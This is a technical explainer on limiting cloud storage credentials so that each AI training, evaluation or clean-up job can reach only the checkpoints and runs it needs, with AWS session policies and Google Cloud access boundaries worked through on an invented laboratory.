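# Narrowing storage credentials to single checkpoints, prefixes and training runs

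## Checkpoints, prefixes and the credentials that reach them

Developers of large AI models save the state of a training run at intervals, as checkpoints, so that they can restart training after a failure, test the model, or build another model on top of it. Many keep their checkpoints in object storage, a service that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all rent out. To read or write there, a program must present a credential, which is a key or token that the provider uses to determine what the program may do. Depending on how the developer configures it, a credential can give access to every checkpoint the developer has kept, the checkpoints from one training run, or a single checkpoint. Narrowing a credential means limiting it to the checkpoints its holder needs.

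A run here is one training effort with its own sequence of checkpoints. A job is one scheduled piece of work on the cluster, the pool of machines that does the training. A run that lasts months usually takes many jobs, because each restart after a failure, each evaluation and each clean-up is a separate job.

### Objects, names and prefixes

An object is one stored file, and a bucket is a named container for objects. Azure calls these blobs and containers. Every object has a key, its full name within the bucket, such as `runs/r101/step-5000/weights-00.bin`. Programs get, put and delete objects by key, and can list the keys in a bucket.

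The key in that example is a single name, although it looks like a path through three folders. Ordinary buckets in S3, AWS's object store, have a flat structure, according to AWS's *Organizing objects in the Amazon S3 console by using folders*, and the web console shows a folder wherever several names begin alike. The slash is only a convention, and AWS notes on its security blog that `home-common-shared.txt` would work as well as `home/common/shared.txt`, since the console gives the slash a special meaning but S3 does not.

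S3 uses prefixes in place of folders. AWS's *Organizing objects using prefixes* defines a prefix as a string of characters at the beginning of the key. It can be any length up to 1,024 bytes, the maximum length of a key. A request to list a prefix returns every key that starts with those characters, even if the match ends partway through a name. A rule for `runs/r10` therefore also matches `runs/r101`, along with everything else from r100 to r109. A closing slash prevents this, because `runs/r10/` matches only keys with a slash after the zero.

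Leaving the trailing slash off a prefix is an easy mistake to make and can go unnoticed for a long time. alexwlchan's *S3 prefixes are not directories* describes an archive that numbered its versions v1, v2, v3 and so on. Listing `v1` without the slash returns only the first version's objects until v10 is added, after which it also returns objects from v10 and v11. Fixed-width names don't fully prevent this. No name among runs r001 to r200 is the beginning of another, but if someone later creates `runs/r101-retry/`, a rule for `runs/r101` will cover that too. Unpadded step numbers are worse, because `step-500` is the beginning of `step-5000`, so a rule meant for one early checkpoint can also cover a much later and more valuable one.

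### What a checkpoint contains

The core of a checkpoint is the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Running the model requires little else, but continuing training from the same point also requires the state of the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that a run resumed without these averages can show large spikes or noisy updates. The remaining contents are small. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists the position in the training data, the state of the random number generator, the step count and the learning-rate schedule.

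Nearly all the size comes from the weights and the optimizer state, and it grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes per parameter for the common setup where the model computes with 16-bit weights and the optimizer keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the calculation is:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size at 70 billion parameters |
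|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| Optimizer state: 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Optimizer state: running average of gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
| Optimizer state: running average of squared gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
| Full checkpoint | 14 | 980 GB |

Other counts differ because developers do not all save the same things. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives about 840 GB for the same size of model, or 12 bytes per parameter, because the job saves only the 32-bit data and rebuilds the 16-bit weights after loading. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports a measured checkpoint of 1,863 GiB for 166.7 billion parameters, saved the same way. AWS's storage blog counts 10 bytes, with 8 for the optimizer. Two 32-bit averages would take up all 8, leaving no room for a 32-bit master copy. The benchmark consortium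 MLCommons lists 912 GB for a 70-billion-parameter checkpoint. That is probably the 14-byte figure in binary units, since 912 GiB is 979 GB.

For access control, how a checkpoint is divided matters more than its total size. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, points out that an attacker who holds a model's weights needs only two more things to use it without restriction: computing power to run it, and its architecture, which the attacker may be able to infer from the weights. The attacker therefore needs only the 140 GB of 16-bit weights from the checkpoint. Some developers already store the weights separately. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a full checkpoint of 923 GB for resuming training and a weights-only copy of about 225 GB for serving and evaluation. If the two copies are stored under different prefixes, an evaluation job can have a credential for the smaller one alone.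 Denying a job access to the weights file does not protect the weights if the job can still read the optimizer state, which includes the master copy of the weights at higher precision.

A checkpoint is also many objects. Training frameworks split a large model across hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and each worker process, called a rank, saves its own share. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), the documentation of a widely used saving library, specifies at least one file per rank. There can be far more. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports 156 files for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The set of files also changes with the number of GPUs. A permission that listed every object in a checkpoint would be long and would go out of date at the next hardware change, so permissions for checkpoints nearly always name a prefix.

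### Principals, policies and credentials

A principal is an identity to which a cloud provider can grant permissions. It may represent a person, but training jobs normally use one made for software. This is a service account on Google Cloud and usually a role on AWS, where a role is an identity with permissions that a trusted party takes on for a limited time. On Google Cloud and Azure, a "role" is instead a named set of permissions that an administrator grants to a principal.

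A policy is the written rule that grants or denies. AWS's *How Amazon S3 works with IAM* distinguishes policies that an administrator attaches to an identity from those attached to a resource such as a bucket; the latter must also name the principals they apply to. Either kind states an effect, one or more actions and one or more resources, and it can add conditions. This statement lets its principal read and write the objects of one run:

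```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/runs/r101/*"
}
```

The asterisk stands for any further characters, so the slash before it keeps the pattern from matching longer names that begin the same way, as it does in a list request. On AWS, listing is an action on the bucket, so the resource in the policy is the bucket's name with no prefix. To confine listing to one run, the administrator adds a condition on the requested prefix. This condition can have the same string-matching fault. In *Weird S3 List Permission*, sak96 shows how a rule for home directories that lets `user` list without the closing slash can expose the directory of `user_with_user_prefix`.

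When a job starts, it obtains a temporary credential that represents its principal, whereas older practice used permanent keys. The credential usually expires within minutes or hours, but until then it works for whoever holds it. The storage service checks that the credential is valid and that the policies allow the request. Unless an administrator has added further conditions, it does not check which program sent the request or from where. A credential's reach is the set of checkpoints that its holder can read, write or delete, and anyone who copies the credential gets the same reach.

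### One credential for every job

In the simplest set-up, a laboratory creates one role or service account for training, gives it access to every checkpoint bucket, and runs all jobs under it. *Zero Trust Architecture for ML Pipelines*, a practitioner guide from AI Security Wire, reports that training jobs frequently have read and write access to entire buckets, although a typical job needs only to read its training data, write its checkpoints and access a few secrets. The guide is unsigned and gives no counts, so it is weak evidence of how common such broad access is, but laboratories have good practical reasons to set up training this way.

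A job that restarts has to read what an earlier job wrote, and it may need more than the latest checkpoint. Maurya and colleagues note that when training becomes unstable, the most workable remedy is often to go back to an earlier state and adjust the settings. A narrow policy can easily fail to allow for this. The sample policy in AI Security Wire's guide, for example, lets the training job write to its checkpoint prefix but not read from it. A job under that policy could save its progress for weeks and then fail to load any of it after a crash.

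People and jobs also often read data that another job wrote. Researchers compare runs, evaluators test models that someone else is training, and fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data, starts from another run's checkpoint. Wan and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, counted how often over six months a job on the company's platform had to load a checkpoint into a different arrangement of GPUs. Resumed pre-training accounted for 1,870 of these loads, moves from one training stage to the next for 13,080, and evaluation for 19,844. Resumed pre-training thus made up about 5 per cent of the total, and tens of thousands of loads served some purpose other than recovery. The figure understates resuming because the count omits jobs that restart on the same arrangement, and ByteDance keeps these checkpoints in its own distributed file systems rather than a public cloud.

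Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* that ByteDance evaluates models while they are still in training, on separate clusters that are often in other data centres. Each evaluation cycle loads the latest checkpoint, merges its pieces and runs the tests, and a bad result can send the training job back to an earlier state. So machines that take no part in training a model also read its checkpoints.

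One role with access to everything satisfies all of these needs, including those that nobody foresaw when the run began. RAND observes that most uses of model weights do not require flexible read access to the full set, and recommends interfaces that resist copying. Such interfaces work well for serving a model to customers. Other uses, including resuming and fine-tuning, do need the full weights, and for them the remaining question is which weights each job can read.

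### A laboratory with 200 runs

The methods can all be compared using one invented example. A laboratory keeps its checkpoints in one S3 bucket, `lab-checkpoints`, under the prefixes `runs/r001/` to `runs/r200/`. Run r001 produced the laboratory's 70-billion-parameter base model. Another 150 runs, including r101, fine-tuned r001's final checkpoint, and the other 49 are independent. Each checkpoint has its own prefix within its run, such as `runs/r101/step-5000/`, and the last one is under `final/`. Finished models go to a separate bucket, `lab-releases`.

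Old checkpoints have to be deleted because they accumulate quickly. MLCommons estimates from the failure rates of large clusters that a run on 16,000 accelerators should save about 155 checkpoints a day. At the 5.29 TB it lists for a model of 405 billion parameters, that is about 820 TB a day. The laboratory therefore runs clean-up jobs alongside its training, evaluation and publishing jobs. The table lists the access each kind of job needs for run r101.

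| Job | Read | Write | Delete | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train r101 | `runs/r001/final/` and `runs/r101/` | `runs/r101/` | Nothing | `runs/r001/final/` and `runs/r101/` |
| Evaluate one step of r101 | `runs/r101/step-5000/` | Nothing in this bucket; scores go elsewhere | Nothing | `runs/r101/step-5000/` |
| Delete old steps of r101 | Nothing | Nothing | Old steps under `runs/r101/` | `runs/r101/` |
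| Publish r101 | `runs/r101/final/` | `r101/` in `lab-releases` | Nothing | `runs/r101/final/` |

The clean-up job needs to see the checkpoints' names but not their contents, so a credential limited to that job could be used to destroy a model but not to leak one. With the evaluation job's credential, an attacker could leak one checkpoint but couldn't damage any. The training job needs the most access, but only to two of the 200 runs. Under the shared role, all four jobs can read, overwrite and delete everything in the bucket.

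Anyone who steals a credential can do everything it permits until it expires. A faulty clean-up script can delete anything its credential allows, and a job that runs an attacker's code, perhaps from a compromised software package, can copy out every checkpoint the job can read.

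## AWS session policies

On AWS, the example laboratory can keep its one shared role and still give each job less access. When a program requests a temporary credential, it can include a session policy, which limits that credential without changing the role. Two jobs can then use credentials from the same role at the same time but reach different checkpoints.

### From the role to the storage request

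The operation that issues the credential is AssumeRole, part of AWS's Security Token Service (STS). AWS's *AssumeRole* documents its inputs and outputs. For the job that trains r101, it works like this:

1. An administrator creates a role, here called `training`, and gives it two policies. The permissions policy sets what the role can do, which in this case is to get, put, delete and list across the whole of `lab-checkpoints`. The trust policy names the principals that may assume the role.
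2. A caller sends STS a session name of its choice and the role's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), the full identifier that AWS gives to a role, bucket or other resource. It can add a session policy and a duration.
3. STS checks that the caller may assume the role. If so, it returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token, which all expire at the same time.
4. The caller passes these three values to the training job.
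5. The job signs each request to S3 with the secret key and attaches the session token. AWS evaluates the policies that apply and allows or refuses that request.

The role's trust policy can name the caller directly or trust the whole AWS account. If it trusts the account, any principal in the account can assume the role if its own policy lets it call AssumeRole on that role. A laboratory that wants only one service to issue checkpoint credentials should therefore name that service's role in the trust policy.

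In step 5, when AWS decides on a later request, it does not evaluate the policies of whoever made the original call, according to its *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*. A service that cannot read the bucket can therefore issue credentials that allow reading it. The service can also issue those credentials to itself, so its lack of direct read access does not make it harmless.

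### The intersection rule

For a role with no grants in the bucket's own policy, this formula gives what a session can do:

**allowed = (role's permissions ∩ session policy) − explicit denies**

The symbol ∩ means that the role's policy and the session policy must both allow the request, so a session policy can never give a job a permission that the role lacks. If the caller sends no session policy, the session gets all of the role's permissions. An explicit deny, which is a statement with the effect `Deny` in any policy that applies, overrides every grant.

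AWS illustrates the rule with a role that can list, get, put and delete in one bucket. The caller passes a session policy that leaves out deletion, and the session can do everything else. The laboratory can narrow by object name in the same way. This session policy gives the r101 training job the access it needs:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
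      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/runs/r001/final/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/runs/r101/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": {
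          "s3:prefix": ["runs/r001/final/*", "runs/r101/*"]
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets the job load the base model's final checkpoint but not write to it. The second lets it save its own checkpoints and load them again after a crash. The third allows listing, and the `s3:prefix` condition limits this to the two runs. A request to list `runs/r101/` passes because the asterisk can match an empty string. AWS will refuse a request to list `runs/` to find out which runs exist, and some checkpoint tools may make that request when they start. No statement allows `s3:DeleteObject`, so the job cannot delete anything, although the role can.

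Suppose the laboratory has also published r101 and frozen its final checkpoint with a bucket policy that denies everyone `s3:PutObject` under `runs/r101/final/`. Three requests from the job would then have the following results.

| Request | Role's permissions | Session policy | Bucket policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put `runs/r101/step-6000/weights-00.bin` | Allow | Allows | No deny | Passes |
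| Get `runs/r102/step-5000/weights-00.bin` | Allow | No matching statement | No deny | The session policy refuses it |
| Put `runs/r101/final/weights-00.bin` | Allow | Allows | Explicit deny | The bucket policy refuses it |

S3's error messages help distinguish these refusals. AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied (403 Forbidden) errors in Amazon S3* gives their wording. The second request fails "because no session policy allows" the action, and the third "with an explicit deny in a resource-based policy". If several types of policy refuse the same request, the message names only one of them, so an engineer who fixes that one may then be refused by another. The same page lists missing encryption-key permissions as a frequent hidden cause. If the laboratory encrypts the bucket with a key it manages in AWS's key service, a job also needs `kms:Decrypt` and `kms:GenerateDataKey`, and by the intersection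 rule the session policy must allow them too.

In August 2026 AWS began to include the ARN of the denying policy in some of these messages. *I Checked the Conditions Under Which the Policy ARN Is Displayed* (2026), a test by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, reports that S3 returned the ARN when a managed session policy contained the deny. A managed policy is one that an administrator stores in the account under its own name. For an inline session policy, whose text the caller sends with the request, S3 returned only the type. This difference matters less for policies like the one above, which block requests by not allowing them, because Classmethod saw no ARN for that kind of refusal. Whoever issues the credentials should keep the text of each session policy with the session name, because people will need that text to work out why a job failed.

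### Grants in the bucket policy

The formula changes if the bucket policy grants access as well as denying it. An administrator can write such a grant in several ways that look equivalent, but a session policy limits the access given by only some of them. The table applies when the role and the bucket are in the same AWS account.

| How the bucket policy identifies the job | Does the session policy limit the grant? |
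|---|---|
| `Principal` is the role's ARN, ending in `role/training` | Yes |
| `Principal` is the session's ARN, ending in `assumed-role/training/` and the session name | No |
| `Principal` is `*`, with a condition that `aws:PrincipalArn` equals the role's ARN | No |

AWS describes the difference between the first two as one of order. It adds a grant to the role before it creates the session, so the session policy then cuts it down along with the role's other permissions. It adds a grant to the session afterwards, and nothing cuts that down. An older copy of AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* gives the same outcome for a request that neither the role's permissions nor the session policy allow. If the bucket policy names the role, AWS refuses the request, and if it names the session, AWS allows it. Counting the third form as a direct grant, the full rule within one account is:

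**allowed = [((role's permissions ∪ grants to the role) ∩ session policy) ∪ direct grants] − explicit denies**

The third form is the easiest to get wrong, because it includes the role's ARN and the administrator will probably expect it to behave like a grant to the role. AWS (2025) states that session policies do not limit it. If someone at the laboratory used this form to let `training` read all of `lab-checkpoints`, every job under the role could read all 200 runs, whatever its session policy allowed. One reason to choose this form is that, as AWS notes, the `aws:PrincipalArn` condition keeps working when an administrator deletes a role and creates a new one with the same name.

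Another weakness of granting access to a named session is that the caller of AssumeRole chooses the session name. Unless the role's trust policy restricts session names, any caller it admits can use the name in the grant and gain that access. AWS recommends granting access to the role instead wherever possible.

The laboratory can keep grants to jobs out of the bucket policy and use it only for denies. It can also add a fourth statement to the session policy that denies every S3 action on anything except the bucket itself and the listed prefixes. AWS checks all policies for explicit denies before it considers any grant, so a direct grant could no longer give the job access to objects from other runs. However, the extra statement makes the session policy longer, and space is limited.

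### How many runs fit

AWS sets these limits on a session:

| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Inline session policy plus the ARNs of any managed ones | 2,048 characters together |
| Inline session policies | 1 |
| Managed policies used as session policies | 10 |
| Each customer-managed policy | 6,144 characters, leaving out white space |
| Session policies and session tags after compression | A separate limit, which STS reports as a percentage |
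| Duration | 15 minutes to 12 hours; 1 hour by default |
| Duration when one role assumes another | 1 hour at most |

AWS doesn't count white space in policies that an administrator stores, but it doesn't mention the same exemption for session policies, so the caller should strip it. Without spaces and line breaks, the r101 policy has 418 characters. Each further run that the job may read and write adds 57 characters: 43 for an ARN in the second statement, with its comma and quotation marks, and 14 for a pattern in the listing condition. Turning the single ARN into a list adds another 2 characters for the brackets. With 28 more runs the total is 2,016, and a 29th would exceed the limit. The policy has room for 29 runs, including r101, besides r001's final checkpoint. If it also includes the fourth statement with the deny, each prefix appears once more and the number of runs falls to 15.

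That is ample for training, which in this laboratory needs access to only two runs, but too little for an evaluation job that compares all 150 models fine-tuned from r001. A wildcard such as `runs/r*/final/*` would cover them, but also the final checkpoints of the 49 independent runs. Managed policies are a better fit for a large group that seldom changes. By the same arithmetic, each can list 101 runs, so two would cover the 150, and their ARNs take up little of the 2,048 characters. An administrator has to create them in advance, in the same account as the role.

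The limit on the compressed size is harder to plan for. STS compresses the inline policy, the managed policies' ARNs and any session tags (labels that policies can refer to), and stores the result in the session token. AWS's *How do I resolve the "PackedPolicyTooLarge" error* says that a caller may not easily determine beforehand how much of the space a request will use. A request can exceed this limit even if its plain text is under 2,048 characters, so 29 runs is an upper bound. A successful call returns the percentage used, so a laboratory can test its longest policy before relying on it. The same page suggests removing the optional statement IDs (the r101 policy has none), using wildcards where appropriate, and passing managed policies by ARN.

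### Renewing the session

The caller can ask for any duration from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, which an administrator can set between 1 and 12 hours. A request for a longer duration fails. When a program already running under one role assumes another, which AWS calls role chaining, the maximum is one hour regardless of the role's setting. A service that issues credentials from inside AWS will normally run under its own role, so most laboratories probably have to work within the one-hour limit.

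With one-hour sessions, a 30-day training job needs at least 720 of them, compared with 60 if each could last 12 hours. A session policy applies to only one session, so the caller must send it again at every renewal. If a mistake in the renewal code gives later sessions broader access than the first, it is easy to miss because the job keeps working. If a renewal fails outright, the job keeps training but cannot save checkpoints. The benefit of short sessions is that a copied credential stops working within an hour, unless the thief can also obtain the renewed ones.

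### Who makes the call

The caller decides whether to send a session policy. AWS's *Create fine-grained session permissions using IAM managed policies* shows why this matters with two hypothetical cases. In one, a security administrator with broad permissions passes a policy that limits his own session to a single bucket, as a precaution he could omit. In the other, developers get their credentials through a broker, a trusted service that holds broad permissions and issues narrower ones. The broker makes the AssumeRole call and includes a policy that limits the developers to one AWS region.

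A training job that calls AssumeRole for itself gets a narrow credential only if it includes the session policy in the call. An attacker who takes over the job can leave the policy out and get access to the whole bucket. The session policy protects against such an attacker only if a trusted party makes the call and the job has no other way to assume the role. The trusted party can be a broker, or the cluster itself if an administrator has set a session policy on the job's service account in Kubernetes, which is widely used software for running jobs on a cluster.

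The r101 policy allows only S3 actions, so the job cannot use its narrow credential to call AssumeRole and regain the full `training` role, unless the trust policy names the job's own session directly. The job is more likely to gain that access through its machine's credentials. If the machine has its own role, for fetching software or writing logs, and the trust policy admits that role, any job that can obtain the machine's credentials can assume `training` without a session policy. An administrator should check which credentials a job can find on its machine before relying on the narrow one.

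The caller must also check the run name before writing it into a policy. If a researcher could register a run called `r1*`, the pattern `runs/r1*/*` would match every run from r100 to r199.

### Clever's use of session policies

Clever, an American education software company, described an early use of session policies in 2019. Its services stored data for thousands of customers in shared S3 buckets, and only the company's own code kept customers' files apart. Smolen explains in *Using IAM Roles with Session Policies for Least Privilege* that the company worried that a coding error deep in a complex program might build the wrong file path and return another customer's data. Separate AWS accounts would have prevented this but would have been difficult to scale to so many customers.

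Clever's file-transfer service assumed its own role a second time whenever it handled a customer's request. It took the customer's number from the authenticated request and used it to write a session policy that limited the new credential to that customer's prefix. The service used this credential for its S3 calls, so S3 rejected a call if a later step produced the wrong customer number. Clever later extended the method to its data pipeline.

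The session policy in Smolen's example allows every S3 action within the customer's prefix. This was safe because the role could only read objects, so the intersection of the two allowed only reads within that prefix. If a laboratory used the same session policy with a shared role that can also delete objects, a training job could delete its whole run.

Smolen calls the method a "double check" and compares it to unit tests, but he gives no count of the errors it caught. It would also work well to prevent mistakes with checkpoints. A clean-up script that narrowed its own access to r101 before deleting anything could not destroy r102 through a mistyped path. The method would do little against an attacker running code inside the service, because the service kept its broad role and permission to assume it again. Guarding against that attacker requires keeping the broad role outside the job.

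### Revoking a session

AWS cannot cancel a temporary credential before it expires, as AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains. But AWS evaluates the credential's permissions at each request, so an administrator can make a stolen credential useless by adding an explicit deny to the role. Removing permissions from the role may not be enough, because direct grants in a bucket policy would stay in force.

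An administrator can revoke a role's sessions with a button in the AWS console. The button attaches a policy called `AWSRevokeOlderSessions`, which denies all actions to every session of that role that began before the button was pressed or within about 30 seconds afterwards. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the margin allows for the time the policy takes to spread through AWS's systems. If an attacker steals r101's credential and the laboratory presses the button, every other job under `training` also loses access and can't save a checkpoint until it has a new credential.

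AWS warns that users may lose unsaved work, which for a training job is everything since the last checkpoint. MLCommons estimated that a run on 16,000 accelerators would save 155 checkpoints a day. At that rate, a job that crashes on a failed save loses up to about nine minutes of training, or some 2,500 accelerator-hours. A job that fetches a new credential and retries loses far less, but its software must do this before the old credential's stated expiry. AWS's command-line tool instead keeps using its cached credential until the credential expires or the user deletes the cache.

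An administrator can spare the other runs by denying only the affected sessions. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* shows how to pick them out, either by session name or by source identity, a label that the caller can set when it assumes a role and that nobody can change afterwards. Suppose that the laboratory names its sessions after the run and the job, as in `r101@job-7`. An administrator could then add this statement to the role:

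```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringLike": {"aws:userid": "AROAEXAMPLEID:r101@*"},
    "DateLessThan": {"aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-10-07T09:00:00Z"}
  }
}
```

The string before the colon stands for the role's unique ID. Both conditions have to hold, so the statement blocks only r101's sessions from before nine o'clock. Without the date condition, it would also block the replacement credentials. Session names cannot contain a slash, so the `@` marks the end of the run name, as a closing slash does in a prefix, and the pattern doesn't match sessions of a run named `r101-retry`. The administrator can delete the statement once the last affected credential has expired, which takes 12 hours at most.

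This method works only if the laboratory gave its sessions distinct names from the start. If every job uses the session name `training`, the administrator cannot single out r101 by name and must either cut off every job or wait for the credential to expire.

Even a correctly targeted deny may come too late to prevent a theft, because AWS cautions that a policy change can take a few minutes to have effect. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an attacker can download the 140 GB of 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in under two minutes. With r101's narrow credential, the attacker could download only r101's checkpoints and the base model's final checkpoint. Without a session policy, the credential would also expose the other 198 runs for as long as it worked.

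## Downscoped tokens on Google Cloud and signed tokens on Azure

On AWS, a program requests and receives a narrow credential in one call to AssumeRole. On Google Cloud, it first obtains a token with all of a service account's permissions, then exchanges it for one with fewer permissions. On Azure, the issuer writes and signs each token itself. As on AWS, the laboratory needs only one broad identity behind these tokens.

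### A boundary for training r101

The tokens on Google Cloud are OAuth 2.0 access tokens, which a program attaches to its requests. A Credential Access Boundary is a set of rules that limits one such token to certain buckets and objects in Cloud Storage, Google's object store. Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview* describes three parts to a rule:

| Field | What it sets |
|---|---|
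| `availableResource` | The one bucket that the rule covers |
| `availablePermissions` | The most that the token can do there, written as one or more roles |
| `availabilityCondition` | Optionally, an expression that must be true of the request, usually a test on the object's name |

A boundary can hold up to ten rules, and the token has no access to any bucket those rules don't cover. Like an AWS session policy, a boundary can only remove permissions, so the service account's own roles must already grant every permission the token needs.

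If the laboratory kept `lab-checkpoints` on Google Cloud, this boundary would suit the job that trains r101:

```json
{
  "accessBoundary": {
    "accessBoundaryRules": [
      {
        "availableResource": "//storage.googleapis.com/projects/_/buckets/lab-checkpoints",
        "availablePermissions": ["inRole:roles/storage.objectViewer"],
        "availabilityCondition": {
          "expression": "resource.name.startsWith('projects/_/buckets/lab-checkpoints/objects/runs/r001/final/') || api.getAttribute('storage.googleapis.com/objectListPrefix', '').startsWith('runs/r001/final/')"
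        }
      },
      {
        "availableResource": "//storage.googleapis.com/projects/_/buckets/lab-checkpoints",
        "availablePermissions": [
          "inRole:roles/storage.objectViewer",
          "inRole:roles/storage.objectCreator"
        ],
        "availabilityCondition": {
          "expression": "resource.name.startsWith('projects/_/buckets/lab-checkpoints/objects/runs/r101/') || api.getAttribute('storage.googleapis.com/objectListPrefix', '').startsWith('runs/r101/')"
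        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule lets the job read and list the base model's final checkpoint. The second lets it read, list and add to its own run. In each condition, the two vertical bars mean "or", and the part after them applies to list requests.

The Storage Object Creator role lets a job create objects but not replace them, because Cloud Storage treats an overwrite as a deletion followed by a creation. The r101 job therefore can't damage its earlier checkpoints, whereas `s3:PutObject` on AWS would let it overwrite them. But some training frameworks record the latest step in a small file that they rewrite at every save. Under this boundary, the first save would work and the second would fail. A third rule could grant the broader Storage Object User role on that one file.

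Rules grant whole roles, not single actions, so some jobs need a role that Google doesn't supply. The clean-up job, for example, has to list and delete objects without reading them. An administrator can create a custom role with only those two permissions, and the boundary can refer to it like one of Google's own. A condition limiting the job to names that begin with `runs/r101/step-` would then keep it out of `final/`.

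Ten rules can cover more than ten runs, because one condition can test for several prefixes. An evaluation job that compares all 150 models fine-tuned from r001 could use ten rules that each cover 15 models. The overview gives no maximum length for a condition, so the laboratory should test a boundary of that size before depending on it.

### Why list requests fail

A condition that tests only object names lets a job read objects but not list them. When the job reads an object, `resource.name` holds that object's full name. Listing is a method on the bucket, so `resource.name` then holds the bucket's name, which can't begin with `runs/r101/`. To allow listing, the condition also has to test `storage.googleapis.com/objectListPrefix`, which holds the prefix from the list request.

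| Request with r101's token | Value of `objectListPrefix` | Condition on names alone | Condition on names or list prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get `runs/r101/step-5000/weights-00.bin` | None | Allows | Allows |
| List `runs/r101/` | `runs/r101/` | Refuses | Allows |
| List `runs/` | `runs/` | Refuses | Refuses |
| List the whole bucket | None | Refuses | Refuses |

The fault is likely to appear during recovery from a crash. A new job can save checkpoints for days without listing anything, but its replacement usually lists the run's files to find the latest step. The replacement could still load any file if given its exact name.

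Adding a rule that grants Storage Object Viewer on the bucket with no condition would fix listing, but it would also let anyone holding the token read all 200 runs, because the role includes read access.

The samples in Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential* have this fault in all four languages, since each tests only `resource.name`. Several also use the first three characters of the object's name as the prefix, which their comments say is for illustration. For any checkpoint in the example laboratory those characters are `run`, so the token would match every run. The samples also build the condition by joining strings. If a researcher could register a run under the name `x') || resource.name.startsWith('`, the finished condition would include a test that every name passes. Quotation marks in run names are therefore dangerous here, although asterisks are harmless, unlike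 on AWS. The issuer should accept only run names made of letters, digits and hyphens, and should add the closing slash itself.

### Server-side and client-side exchange

Google describes the usual arrangement in the documentation of its Python library. A broker runs on a server in a private network, and jobs send it authenticated requests for narrow tokens. In the server-side exchange, Google makes each of those tokens:

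1. The broker obtains an ordinary access token for the service account.
2. It sends this token and the boundary to Google's Security Token Service, which shares a name with the AWS service but works separately from it.
3. The service returns a narrow token and the number of seconds until it expires, which is 3,600 in Google's example.
4. The broker passes both to the job, and the job attaches the token to its requests to Cloud Storage.
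5. The job asks the broker for a new token before the old one expires.

The expiry time in step 4 is easy to omit when passing on the token. Google's Python library treats a token without an expiry time as one that never expires, so training code that passes on only the token could work for an hour and then fail at its next save.

In the client-side exchange, the broker fetches cryptographic material from the same service once. It can then make as many tokens as it needs locally for a set period, such as an hour, each with its own boundary. Google Cloud recommends this method because it avoids a network call for every token, and recommends the server-side exchange only for customers whose library doesn't support the client-side one. Google's libraries currently support the client-side exchange only in Java, from version 1.32.1 of a dedicated package, and the server-side exchange in Go, Java,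 Node.js and Python.

Google Cloud's *Package com.google.auth.credentialaccessboundary (1.40.0)* describes making tokens locally as useful when boundaries change often or a program needs many different tokens. If all 200 of the laboratory's runs were training at once and each renewed its token hourly, the broker would make 200 exchanges an hour. Even if each of 16,000 workers requested its own token hourly, the broker would make between four and five exchanges a second. These rates are low enough that a laboratory whose broker is in Python has no strong reason to rewrite it in Java.

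The client in "client-side" is the broker, not the training job. Anyone with the cryptographic material can make tokens with up to the full permissions of the service account, so the material must never reach a job, and neither must the ordinary token from step 1. Google's samples for the receiving side create the narrow token in the same process that uses it, again for illustration, but a job built that way has the broad credential in memory.

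To stop a stolen token before it expires, an administrator has to change the service account's permissions. A boundary can only reduce those permissions, so removing the account's role on the bucket disables every token derived from the account, usually within minutes, including those used by other runs. Google Cloud has no equivalent of the AWS session name that would allow a narrower block. The administrator could instead add a condition to the account's role that excludes `runs/r101/`, but this would also block r101's legitimate job, and the thief could still read the base model.

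### Cloud Storage only, and OAuth tokens only

Boundaries work only for Cloud Storage. A job that also writes logs to another Google service or fetches a password from a secret store needs a second credential. If that credential can read the checkpoints, narrowing the first token doesn't protect them. For other services, Google recommends creating several service accounts with different roles.

A token can carry only one boundary, so the r101 job can't narrow its own token further for a helper program that needs a single checkpoint. It has to request another token from the broker.

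The restriction to OAuth access tokens matters most for software written for S3. Cloud Storage accepts requests in S3's format, so many such tools can use it once their endpoint is changed. They normally authenticate with an HMAC key, which consists of an access ID and a secret that the tool uses to sign each request. On Google Cloud this key belongs to a service account and lasts until someone deactivates it. A boundary can't limit it, because it isn't an access token. A checkpoint tool with an HMAC key for the laboratory's shared service account can therefore read every run indefinitely, whatever boundaries the broker puts on the tokens it issues.

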